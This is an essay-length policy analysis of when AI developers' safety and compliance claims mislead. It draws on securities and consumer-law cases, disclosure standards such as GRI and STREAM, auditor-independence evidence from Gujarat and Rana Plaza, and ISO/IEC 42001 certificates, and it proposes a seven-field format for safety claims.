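The health insurer Cigna described its compliance efforts in its annual reports and published a code of ethics about acting with integrity. After regulators found serious violations in its Medicare business, shareholders sued, arguing that these statements had led them to think the company was following the rules. The court dismissed the case. It called the code of ethics a "textbook example" of puffery and held that "such generic statements do not invite reasonable reliance", as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) reports. The statements about compliance efforts were slightly more concrete,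 but Cigna had surrounded them with remarks that the regulations were complicated and changeable, which the court thought suggested caution rather than confidence.

The same court had reached the opposite result in 2014 in a case about JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar told investors about its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored it around the clock, but not that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the lawsuit go ahead. Another law firm, Dorsey & Whitney (2019), compared the two cases and concluded that the court had effectively given companies guidance on describing their compliance policies.

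If Birch followed that guidance, it would probably choose one of the first two sentences below for its reports to investors. The last column is a guess at how a court would apply these cases.

| What Birch writes | What it leaves out | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is central to everything we do" | The safety team has two people | Puffery |
| "We have policies intended to support compliance with complex and evolving AI standards" | Nobody checks whether staff follow the policies | Too generic and tentative, as in Cigna |
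| "We believe our controls comply with the White House accord" | The safety team told the board that they don't | Misleading, as in Kagan's example |
| "Specialists monitor our models around the clock" | The monitors miss most attacks | Misleading, as in JinkoSolar |

The puffery rule has a reasonable argument behind it. Nearly every company can write that safety is central to its work, whether or not it is, so the sentence is almost no evidence and a sensible investor would ignore it. If such sentences could support a fraud case, shareholders could sue over almost any misconduct by quoting the company's code of ethics.

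But many readers are less sceptical than the reasonable investor, as the FTC's survey about "green" products and Jin and colleagues' experiment suggest. The rule also gives companies a bad incentive. Alder takes a legal risk when it describes its testing in detail, because a detail may turn out wrong or incomplete, while Birch takes hardly any risk by being vague. A cautious lawyer would tell Alder to write more like Birch, and customers would then lose the details that distinguish the two companies.

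Vagueness doesn't fully protect a company. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a federal trial court in New York later rejected the argument that the Cigna decision shields all corporate codes of conduct from securities claims. In consumer law, the FTC advises marketers not to make unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers read so much into them.

It is hard to predict how a court would treat the phrase "aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". It is more specific than "we value safety" because it names a real document. But the framework has no pass mark, so a company could argue that the phrase promises nothing in particular.

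### Breaking a code in Europe

European consumer law has a rule specifically about codes of conduct. It is Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under this rule, a company that breaks a commitment in a code misleads consumers if:

- it undertook to be bound by the code;
- the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm" and somebody could verify whether the company kept it;
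- the company tells consumers in its marketing or sales that it is bound by the code;
- the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as buying the product, that they wouldn't have taken otherwise.

A commitment to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" is firm and verifiable. A commitment to "aim to hold" a board meeting falls between firm and aspirational, and a court could rule either way. A promise to work with industry peers "as appropriate" would almost certainly fail the test, so a company could advertise it and do very little about it without breaching this rule. A company could also limit its legal risk by writing that its work "draws on" a code, because it would not be claiming to be bound by the code.

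The rule has a sensible purpose, because companies might refuse to set ambitious goals if they could be sued for missing them. But it also rewards companies for joining codes full of soft promises.

The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, which includes claiming to have signed a code when the company hasn't. Its general ban on misleading consumers covers claims about the extent of a company's commitments and can apply "even if the information is factually correct". If xAI told consumers only that it had signed up to the EU's AI code, the blacklist probably wouldn't apply, because xAI did sign one chapter. The general ban might apply if the average consumer took this to mean the whole code and bought the product for that reason. However, the directive protects only consumers, so a hospital group that bought a model because of the same claim would need another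 legal remedy.

For environmental claims, the EU has gone further. Directive 2024/825 amends the 2005 directive, and its rules have applied since 27 September 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Updated Q&A on the Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2026). Several of its provisions deal with the same gaps that AI conformity claims leave open:

- **Labels:** A sustainability label must come from a public authority or a certification scheme that meets the directive's requirements, as D&T's *Greenwashing Deadline Six Months Away* (2026) explains.
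- **Scope:** A company can't make an environmental claim about its whole business if the claim is true of only part of it.
- **Generic claims:** A company can't call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance.
- **Promises about the future:** A company needs a public plan with measurable targets and dates, and the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that a third party has to verify such claims.

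These provisions cover environmental claims, not AI safety claims. Birch can't put a leaf logo it designed itself on a data centre and call it sustainable, but the directive doesn't stop it from designing a "responsible AI" badge for its chatbot. The general ban would still apply to the badge, but an authority would have to show that the badge misleads people. For the leaf logo, the authority would only have to show that the logo isn't backed by an approved scheme.

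One addition, which covers more than environmental claims, bars a company from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a distinctive feature of its own. This comes close to a legal ban on advertising a claim with a likelihood ratio of one. As AI regulation grows, the rule could matter to companies that advertise their compliance with the AI Act.

### The Safe Harbor precedent

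The nearest precedent for enforcing self-declared conformity comes from privacy law. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. In 2000, the United States and the European Commission set up a scheme called Safe Harbor to allow such transfers. An American company could declare to the US Department of Commerce each year that it followed a set of privacy principles, and European companies could then send it data.

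Joining Safe Harbor was voluntary, but a company that falsely told the public it was a member committed a deceptive practice, which the FTC could pursue under its ordinary powers. The FTC brought roughly 40 Safe Harbor cases. In January 2014, for example, it announced settlements with twelve companies, including three American football teams, that had let their certifications lapse but still claimed they were current. The settlements banned the companies from misrepresenting their membership again.

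Nearly all the cases were of this kind. The FTC accused companies of breaking the privacy principles themselves in only a handful of cases, including those against Google and Facebook. In the Google case, settled in 2011, the FTC alleged that the company had used Gmail users' information to launch a social network without giving them the notice and choice that the principles required.

Lapsed members were easier to catch because an official could compare a company's website with the Department of Commerce's public list, whereas catching a breach of the principles required finding out what the company was doing with people's data. The FTC followed a similar pattern under Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 after the EU's highest court had struck it down. The same court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020.

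In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, had failed to carry out its promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases. Websites had continued to display the seal, so visitors were relying on checks that hadn't happened. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

The White House accord is voluntary too, but Safe Harbor suggests that consumer law could make it partly enforceable. If Birch has no auditor but tells customers in January that it has met its accord commitments, the FTC could treat that claim as it treated the football teams' claims. The FTC has counted failure to perform promised services as deceptive since at least 1983. But if Birch has hired the two consultants and claims that its controls are "operating as intended", an official would have to investigate the controls, and might also have to argue about what Birch intended. Enforcement on the Safe Harbor model would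 therefore mostly address the claims that are easiest to check, which often reveal the least about safety.

### California's rule on misleading statements

SB 53, the California law that requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, also bans two kinds of "materially false or misleading" statements, according to the text published by Public.Law. No frontier developer may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also barred from making them about whether they have carried out and complied with their own frameworks.

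The word "misleading" means that a company can break the law with a half-truth. Suppose Alder gives its testers five weeks instead of the promised six, then announces that "outside specialists tested our new model, as our framework requires". Outside specialists did test the model, so Alder might argue that each part of the sentence is accurate, but readers would conclude that Alder had met the requirement in full.

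The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest manager who never asked how long the testing lasted might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness one. This exception resembles the Omnicare rule, under which a company needs both a sincere opinion and roughly the basis for it that investors would expect. It is more lenient than the FTC's test, under which good faith is no defence.

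The legislature added the exception while weakening the bill in other ways. A California State Assembly analysis lists it alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception is most useful to a company whose framework is ambiguous. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer could argue that its reading of its own rule was sincere and reasonable. Clearer rules would make that defence harder, so the exception gives developers another small incentive to write unclear ones.

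It is also uncertain whether "we complied with our framework" can be misleading when the framework requires very little. An attorney general could argue that the claim gives a false impression of strict safeguards. Birch would answer that the framework is on its website, where anyone can see how little it promises. Birch probably has the stronger argument, at least if the court assumes, as courts tend to, that readers are careful.

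Any ban on misleading statements may also discourage companies from discussing risks at all, since they can avoid violating it by saying nothing. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring developers to publish frameworks and reports on their models. But an engineer who would otherwise have explained a safety problem in an interview might still check with the legal department first.

### Legal rewards for following NIST

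Some states have tried to give companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary framework. A company that had to prove in court that it followed the framework would need more evidence than a statement on its website.

Texas has such a law, in force since January 2026. It bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under it, though licensing agencies can impose limited sanctions. In the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the clause about NIST's guidance on generative AI and other recognised frameworks belongs to a list of ways in which a defendant may have discovered its own violation. The drafting is awkward, but on the most natural reading, a company can use this defence only if it substantially complies with a framework and also discovers the violation through an internal review, so a company that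 followed NIST's guidance but learned of the violation from the attorney general's letter couldn't use it. DLA Piper (2025) leaves out the second condition and summarises the defence as if substantial compliance were enough by itself.

The Texas clause refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so a company can't rely on having followed an old one. But "substantially complies" is an odd test for a document made up largely of suggestions. A judge would have to decide how many of them are enough, which NIST has never done. Such a ruling could give the phrase "follows the NIST framework" a clearer meaning, at least in Texas. Until then, the defence mainly gives strong and weak companies alike another reason to write that they follow it.

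Colorado, by contrast, has dropped a defence that its 2024 AI act would have given companies if they found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or a comparable one. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, which will apply from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

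Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that the loss matters less than it seems, because the new law replaces vague duties with clearer ones, such as notifying consumers. Companies can now follow definite rules instead of "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". The phrase describes the risk well, though it may be unfair to companies that took their assessments seriously. A legal reward for following a framework can lead companies to improve their safety work, their paperwork, or both.

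### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating two of the companies behind the White House accord. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation the day after the signing, although it had begun that summer. In mid-October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

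Each of the FTC's document demands is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

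The request for marketing materials alongside safety records would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The FTC would make such a request if it were looking for half-truths, but the request is also routine in consumer protection cases. The FTC hasn't said which statements interest it, if any, and a subpoena isn't an accusation. The agency may be more concerned with the incidents themselves, since its powers cover unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

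On 14 October, at least eight U.S. states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and that the company had deceived adults, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Curi writes that part of the complaint is about misleading users on the chatbot's safety. Unless the parties settle, a judge may have to decide which of OpenAI's statements about safety were specific enough to mislead anyone.

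## What wording and disclosure would make a claim informative?

A judge who rules on OpenAI's safety statements will be interpreting words the company published long before. Some standards bodies avoid this problem by deciding in advance what a company may write about their standards and what it must do first.

### Standards that control the words

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes standards that companies use to report their effects on the economy, the environment and people. GRI (2021) allows two claims about these standards and provides a sentence for stating each one.

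A company that meets all nine of GRI's requirements writes that it has reported "in accordance with" the standards, and gives the start and end dates of the reporting period. If it can't meet all nine, it may be able to write that it has reported "with reference to" them. That claim has only three requirements: the company publishes an index of what it reported, includes the "with reference to" sentence, and emails GRI. The sentence covers only "the information cited in this GRI content index", so a company that picked five easy topics can't use it to imply that it reported on everything.

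GRI also limits what companies can leave out. They can omit most of the required information, but only if it doesn't apply, the law forbids reporting it, it is confidential, or they don't have it, and they must explain which reason applies. If a required item is about a policy the company doesn't have, the company can comply by saying so. GRI sets no thresholds for performance, so a company with a poor pollution record could still report "in accordance with" its standards, a phrase that describes how much the company disclosed.

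The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) cover how investment managers calculate and present their returns. They are voluntary, but according to CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020), a firm that chooses to comply must meet every requirement that applies to it. Under the wording rules listed in Finance Train's study guide *GIPS*, a firm can't claim partial compliance or describe its calculation method as "consistent" with the standards. It also can't make the claim about a single client's portfolio, except in a report to that client. Without these rules, a manager with forty portfolios could advertise the best one, truthfully add that it used the GIPS formula, and let investors assume the standards covered the whole business.

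International Accounting Standards (IAS) have a similar rule because companies used to claim compliance despite exceptions. O'Reilly's *Accounting policies and changes* explains that they frequently ignored the standard on pensions, and many didn't disclose what they paid their key personnel. Critics called this "IAS lite". Now a company must make an "explicit and unreserved" statement of compliance, and can't make one unless it meets every requirement. AASB's *Compliance with Australian Accounting Standards* contains the Australian version of this rule. According to Better Regulation's *Compliance with IFRS Accounting Standards* (2024), a newer international standard lets some subsidiaries disclose less, but a company that uses it must say so in the same statement. This keeps readers from assuming that the company followed the full rules.

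ISO 26000, the international guidance on social responsibility, contains recommendations but no requirements, so an auditor has nothing to certify. ISO treats a claim of certification as a misuse of the document, which stops consultancies from selling certificates that resemble those for ISO 14001. ISO's guidance on wording lets an organisation write that it used ISO 26000 as a guide.

An all-or-nothing rule like the accountants' wouldn't work for NIST's AI framework, which is also guidance. GRI's lower claim is a better model. NIST could ask companies to say they used the framework "as a guide" and to publish an index of which parts they used and for which models.

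### When companies claim full compliance anyway

Defining terms strictly doesn't stop companies from using them without meeting the definition. In Britain, listed companies report against the UK Corporate Governance Code. They may depart from its provisions, but Flockhart, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the listing rules require them to disclose this and give reasons. A company can therefore explain a departure honestly in a paragraph instead of claiming full compliance.

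The Financial Reporting Council, which looks after the UK Corporate Governance Code, examined 100 companies for its *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020) and found that 58 claimed full compliance. One provision of the code is about bringing directors' pension contributions into line with those of the workforce. Of the 58 companies, 43 reported no departure from this provision, although their directors' pensions were out of line with no date for changing this, or the company hadn't fully disclosed them. The other 15 claims were consistent with what the review found on this one provision.

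The FRC blamed a habit of treating full compliance as the goal. It also found companies hiding departures behind ambiguous language and unnecessary references to other pages. After it published guidance on the problem, reporting improved somewhat. In FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021), 43% of the companies whose pensions still departed from the code disclosed this, compared with 16% the year before. FRC (2025) found that companies were increasingly giving clear reasons for departures. Only 25 of the 100 companies it reviewed disclosed a departure, compared with about 40 in 2020. This could mean more companies now follow the whole code, or more are not disclosing their departures.

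This is a poor record for a rule that was clear about what companies should do. But the FRC could catch the false claims by comparing a company's statement with the pension figures in its annual report. Nobody can check "we align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" that way. Clear wording turns some misleading claims into false ones, which is an improvement if someone checks them.

The FRC's 2021 review also suggests wording for companies that did not comply with every provision. They can write that they complied with all of them "except for Provision 9", and give the page where they explain why. An AI company could easily do the same.

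### Seven things to include

These rules, and the failures of AI companies' claims, suggest seven fields that an informative safety claim should have:

| Field | What it stops a company from doing |
|---|---|
| Criterion and version | Deciding later which document it meant |
| Models and activities covered | Letting readers assume that "our models" includes the ones only its engineers use |
| Exceptions | Hiding a gap inside a general claim of compliance |
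| Evidence | Presenting a written policy as if it were a test result |
| Assessor | Letting "reviewed" suggest an outside check that didn't happen |
| Date | Describing an old check in the present tense |
| What would show the claim false | Making a claim that no discovery could contradict |

The last field, which asks what would make the claim false, is the least familiar and probably the most useful. If a company can't fill it in, almost any weak company can make the same claim, and the claim's likelihood ratio will be close to one. Filling it in also requires a company to choose what its words mean. A company that writes "this is false if any of our models lacks a written risk assessment" has told readers that "our models" means all of them.

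### The two claims, rewritten

Alder and Birch have both written, "We align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework." With the seven fields, Alder's statement might become:

> We compared our practice with all 72 outcomes in version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The comparison covers every model we run, including those that only our engineers use. Two outcomes don't apply to us, for reasons given on our website. We found nine gaps and closed them. Our own staff did the comparison, finished it on 20 November 2026 and published the result for each outcome. This statement is false if we were running any model on that date without a written risk assessment.

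An honest version from Birch would be shorter:

> In 2023 we arranged our existing policies under the four headings of version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The policies cover the two models we sell, which we designed later. We haven't compared our practice with most of the framework's individual outcomes, and nobody outside the company has checked our work. This statement is false if the policies don't exist.

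Both are still first-party claims, and Alder's staff may have judged their own work too generously. But a customer can now see that the two companies did different things, and can ask Alder for the risk assessment of any model.

The second claim is "An external auditor reviewed our safeguards." The word "reviewed" could cover several jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Suppose both companies' auditors have finished by the summer of 2027:

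| Field | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion and version | A test plan that the evaluators wrote and published in November 2026 | Birch's own safety policies, in their December 2026 version |
| Models and activities covered | Every model in training or use | The two models that Birch sells |
| Exceptions | The physical security of data centres | The consultants didn't test the models or see any incident records |
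| Evidence | Three months of attacks on the models, plus training logs and incident records | Two days of reading policy documents |
| Assessor and conclusion | A specialist evaluation firm, which found that the safeguards stopped 11 of 12 kinds of attack and published its report | A consultancy, which gave no opinion on whether the safeguards work and wrote a private memo |
| Date | November 2026 to February 2027 | April 2027 |
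| False if | The evaluators got less access than this, or Alder removed a finding from their report | The consultants didn't read the documents |

Birch would probably rather disclose nothing than publish its column. A hospital could make that omission easy to notice by including the seven fields in its purchasing questionnaire.

Alder also takes a risk by admitting that one kind of attack works, because a careless reader might prefer Birch's old sentence, which contains no such admission. Specific claims also give critics more to argue about, just as raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. These risks are much smaller if Birch has to fill in the same form, because a customer who sees both columns is unlikely to think Birch's safeguards are better.

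### Formats for reporting model tests

Researchers have already designed more detailed formats for one kind of evidence, tests of what a model can do. Developers publish the results of such tests in model reports, also called system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere, sets out 28 criteria for how these reports should describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria include reporting the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how well human experts did.

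STREAM also has criteria for stating which results would change the conclusion. In one example, a developer decides before the test that a score below 60% on questions about laboratory problems, the score of a novice with a science degree, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A reader who knows this interpretation can check whether the developer kept to it.

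*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would have falsified the conclusions. All three researchers were applying a standard they had helped to write, though they sent the results to the companies for comment.

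A missing detail can make a true result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its older model o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. A reader could reasonably conclude that o3 was no more capable in this area. SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, and it couldn't have followed the recommendation, which SecureBio published later. But it didn't warn readers that the easier version might be too easy to separate the two models.

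No large developer seems to have announced that it follows STREAM, though some may use it privately as a checklist. The same is true of most rival formats, such as *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting the context of an evaluation, including the conditions in which the evaluators worked. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation Cards* that most such formats "remain proposals on paper".

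Reuel and colleagues also measured how much developers and others report about their tests, using about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the level of randomness or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and developers gave none.

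These settings can change a score considerably. In 94 of 181 sets of results that came from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than 5%. Most results can't be compared this way, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one party.

Their finding that the documentation of a typical benchmark was only 10.7% complete probably exaggerates the problem. They had detailed records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the typical benchmark had no such record, and they had invented some of the fields they looked for.

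Governments are still working out what good practice is. In February 2026, NIST said it had recently opened its draft practices for automated benchmark tests to public comment. In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which aims at shared ways of understanding advanced AI systems.

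The G7 countries already back a reporting framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies describe how they reduce risks. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) reviewed its first round for the Brookings Institution. They found that the framework's flexibility let many kinds of organisation take part but made their reports hard to compare. Fewer organisations would probably have taken part in a stricter form, at least at first.

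### Would the details help attackers?

Some of this disclosure could be dangerous. Alder has good reason to keep secret how its biosecurity monitor works, and publishing test questions about biological weapons could teach people something about those weapons.

The objection is right about those details, but most of the seven fields don't need them. An attacker gains very little from knowing the date of a test, who ran it or which models it covered. The hard field is exceptions, because an honest list might include a weakness that Alder hasn't fixed yet. Alder can handle this by giving different readers different amounts of detail:

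| Who sees it | What Alder tells them about its biosecurity monitor |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Which models it covers, who tested it and when, how often it failed, and that Alder has withheld some details |
| Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Which kinds of request it handles worst |
| An independent assessor or a government institute | How it works, and which attacks currently get past it |

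Under STREAM, a company loses no credit for leaving out sensitive information if its report confirms that an independent party received the information and includes that party's statement about it. Redacted material can also be useful. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps are blacked out, but readers can still see what sort of answer the model had to produce and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test.

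The same approach could correct some of the misleading zeros in the White House scores, because an assessor could confirm that a company protects its model weights well without publishing how.

A company could also label anything embarrassing "sensitive", so somebody else should decide what to withhold. SecureBio, which tests models for developers, doesn't let them redact its results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. When it removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. This is a good policy, although SecureBio also withholds protected intellectual property, which a company could try to define broadly. The UK AISI reports that its Canadian counterpart, Canada's AI Safety Institute, similarly favours maximum transparency but would withhold details such as datasets on weapons and methods for defeating safeguards.

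GRI says companies should cite confidentiality as a reason for withholding information only in exceptional cases, because citing it often makes their reports less credible. Alder is probably being prudent if it withholds one detail about its monitor, but customers should disregard Birch's claim if Birch marks five of its seven fields confidential. With either company, customers still have to trust whoever saw the withheld details.

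### Would companies just tick the boxes?

Fixed fields may also encourage companies to fill in forms instead of thinking about safety. The FRC found this attitude among British companies. Model cards, a standard format for documenting AI models, have a related problem. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. The sections that developers completed least often included those on evaluation and limitations, the ones a cautious user would want most.

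McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers to their reporting standard, STREAM, by asking narrower questions. A report can easily satisfy "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with a paragraph that contains no useful information, so they preferred to ask about the question-writers' experience in the subject and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They accept that a report could still meet the standard while describing highly flawed tests. STREAM measures the quality of reporting, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

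A ticked box can still be informative if the question is specific enough. Birch can fill in all seven fields in ten minutes, but one of its answers will be "two days of reading policy documents", which is useful to the customer even if Birch gave the question little thought. Nobody should score companies by how many fields they complete, because Alder and Birch would both get seven out of seven. Reuel and colleagues avoid this mistake by showing readers what is missing without giving a grade.

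The form also has to stay short. Reuel and colleagues note that forms completed by hand duplicate work already done for system cards, and that few people have filled them in. Their own tool automatically collects what it can from published results. That works for test settings, but no tool can find an exception that a company hasn't written down. Seven fields are few enough for a company to complete by hand, and it can add explanations in prose underneath, as British companies do when they depart from a provision of their code.

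## What verification would make a claim believable?

If Alder fills in its seven fields honestly, a customer learns a lot. But Birch could copy Alder's answers, so somebody has to check the answers. The White House accord, like most auditing arrangements, lets each company choose and pay its own checker. An experiment in India measured how much this arrangement matters.

### Who picks the auditor and who pays

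Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to get an outside audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

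Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for four changes:

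1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

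Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the colleges' measurements put only 41% within it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Someone inventing a reading would probably choose one just below the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

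For all the pollutants together, the new system removed most of the false passes:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a pass. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, they passed about 65% of those above it under the old system and about 14% under the new one. The ratio was therefore about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one. If AI audits were equally accurate, a customer who thought that 30% of companies were strong would put the chance that a particular company was strong at 40% after it passed under the old system, and at 75% after it passed under the new one.

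Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. This was probably because the regulator punished serious violations. About a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. The White House accord has no comparable penalty for a company whose auditor finds a problem.

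Some reports were still false under the full set of changes, and because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. A plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecking would do less good if auditors could still win new customers by being known as lenient.

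Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. The colleges could repeat a measurement with the same technology and compare the result with a legal limit. A second evaluator could also repeat a random fifth of the tests on an AI model if the developer kept the exact version tested, but nobody can remeasure how well a board committee "oversees" safety.

### What the auditor was asked to inspect

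An honest auditor can still give false comfort if the contract doesn't cover the main danger. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,130 people, most of them factory workers. Several clothing buyers had considered working conditions there, at least on paper, and auditors had visited.

One buyer was Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. Its code required suppliers to obey the law and maintain a safe workplace, and Loblaw hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas to check them. According to *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025), Loblaw ordered a $1,200 "basic social audit", which the factory paid for. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas offered an audit that included the building's structure. After the collapse, Loblaw's executive chairman told the company's annual meeting that its audits "do not cover structural integrity".

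In its basic audits in 2011 and 2012, Bureau Veritas reported 30 violations at Loblaw's supplier in the building, including a missing factory licence. Its 2011 report also mentioned construction on the seventh storey and included photographs of illegally built floors. Doorey recounts that neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on the violations. Loblaw's orders made up about half of the supplier's work, so Loblaw had more influence than most buyers would have.

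The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited another clothing factory in the same building in June 2012. In *More for show than safety*, the Berlin human rights group ECCHR asks why the audit report described the construction quality as good if assessing the structure wasn't part of the job. TÜV Rheinland replies in *Bangladesh* (2018) that its auditors did not have that task, and reports that the German government office handling the complaint agreed. The OECD, whose guidelines for multinational companies were at issue, records that mediation failed and that the office recommended further discussion of how to improve social audits.

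An Ontario appeal court took a similar view of Bureau Veritas in 2018. It held that the auditor owed the victims no duty to check the structure, because the auditor had never undertaken to do so (Law Times, *No duty of care on service provider to third party*).

It seems fair not to blame an auditor for not doing a job nobody gave it. But this means a customer can't count on Birch's two consultants to worry about anything outside their contract. If ECCHR has described the TÜV Rheinland report correctly, the report is also a warning that an auditor should say nothing reassuring about a matter it hasn't examined, because readers will assume that it has.

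### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Several AI companies already hold certificates from outside auditors. Anthropic (2025) announced in January that it had obtained one for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It called the certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

The certificate covers the management system, not the models. A company could carefully assess a dangerous model, record who approved it, release it, and still have an orderly management system.

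A certificate may also cover only part of a company. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, says in a footnote that its certificate is "limited to" the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, including the agents and tools that use its own and other companies' models. The footnote specifies the company's role, as a producer and provider of AI, and cites a dated statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the company applies. These details would fill several of the seven fields, but not the one for test results.

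Readers of other certificates have to look up similar details:

- Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and directs users of its consumer products to another article. A customer would need the certificate itself to know exactly what it covers.
- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its certificate as validation that it is "taking proactive steps" to manage AI risks, and lists the covered services separately.
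- OpenAI has a certificate under a different standard, for information security. It names the company's programming interface, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so people who use the free version of ChatGPT shouldn't assume that it covers them.

This system has some protections that the accord lacks. An accreditation board had approved Anthropic's certifier, and Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lets anyone confirm that the company has a certificate. A newer standard sets requirements for certifiers, including competence and impartiality, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

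The certificate is therefore probably evidence of organised risk management. But the mixed results for ISO 14001, the equivalent environmental standard, are a reason to be cautious about inferring more. A weak company that is good at paperwork could also get certified.

### Four levels of assurance

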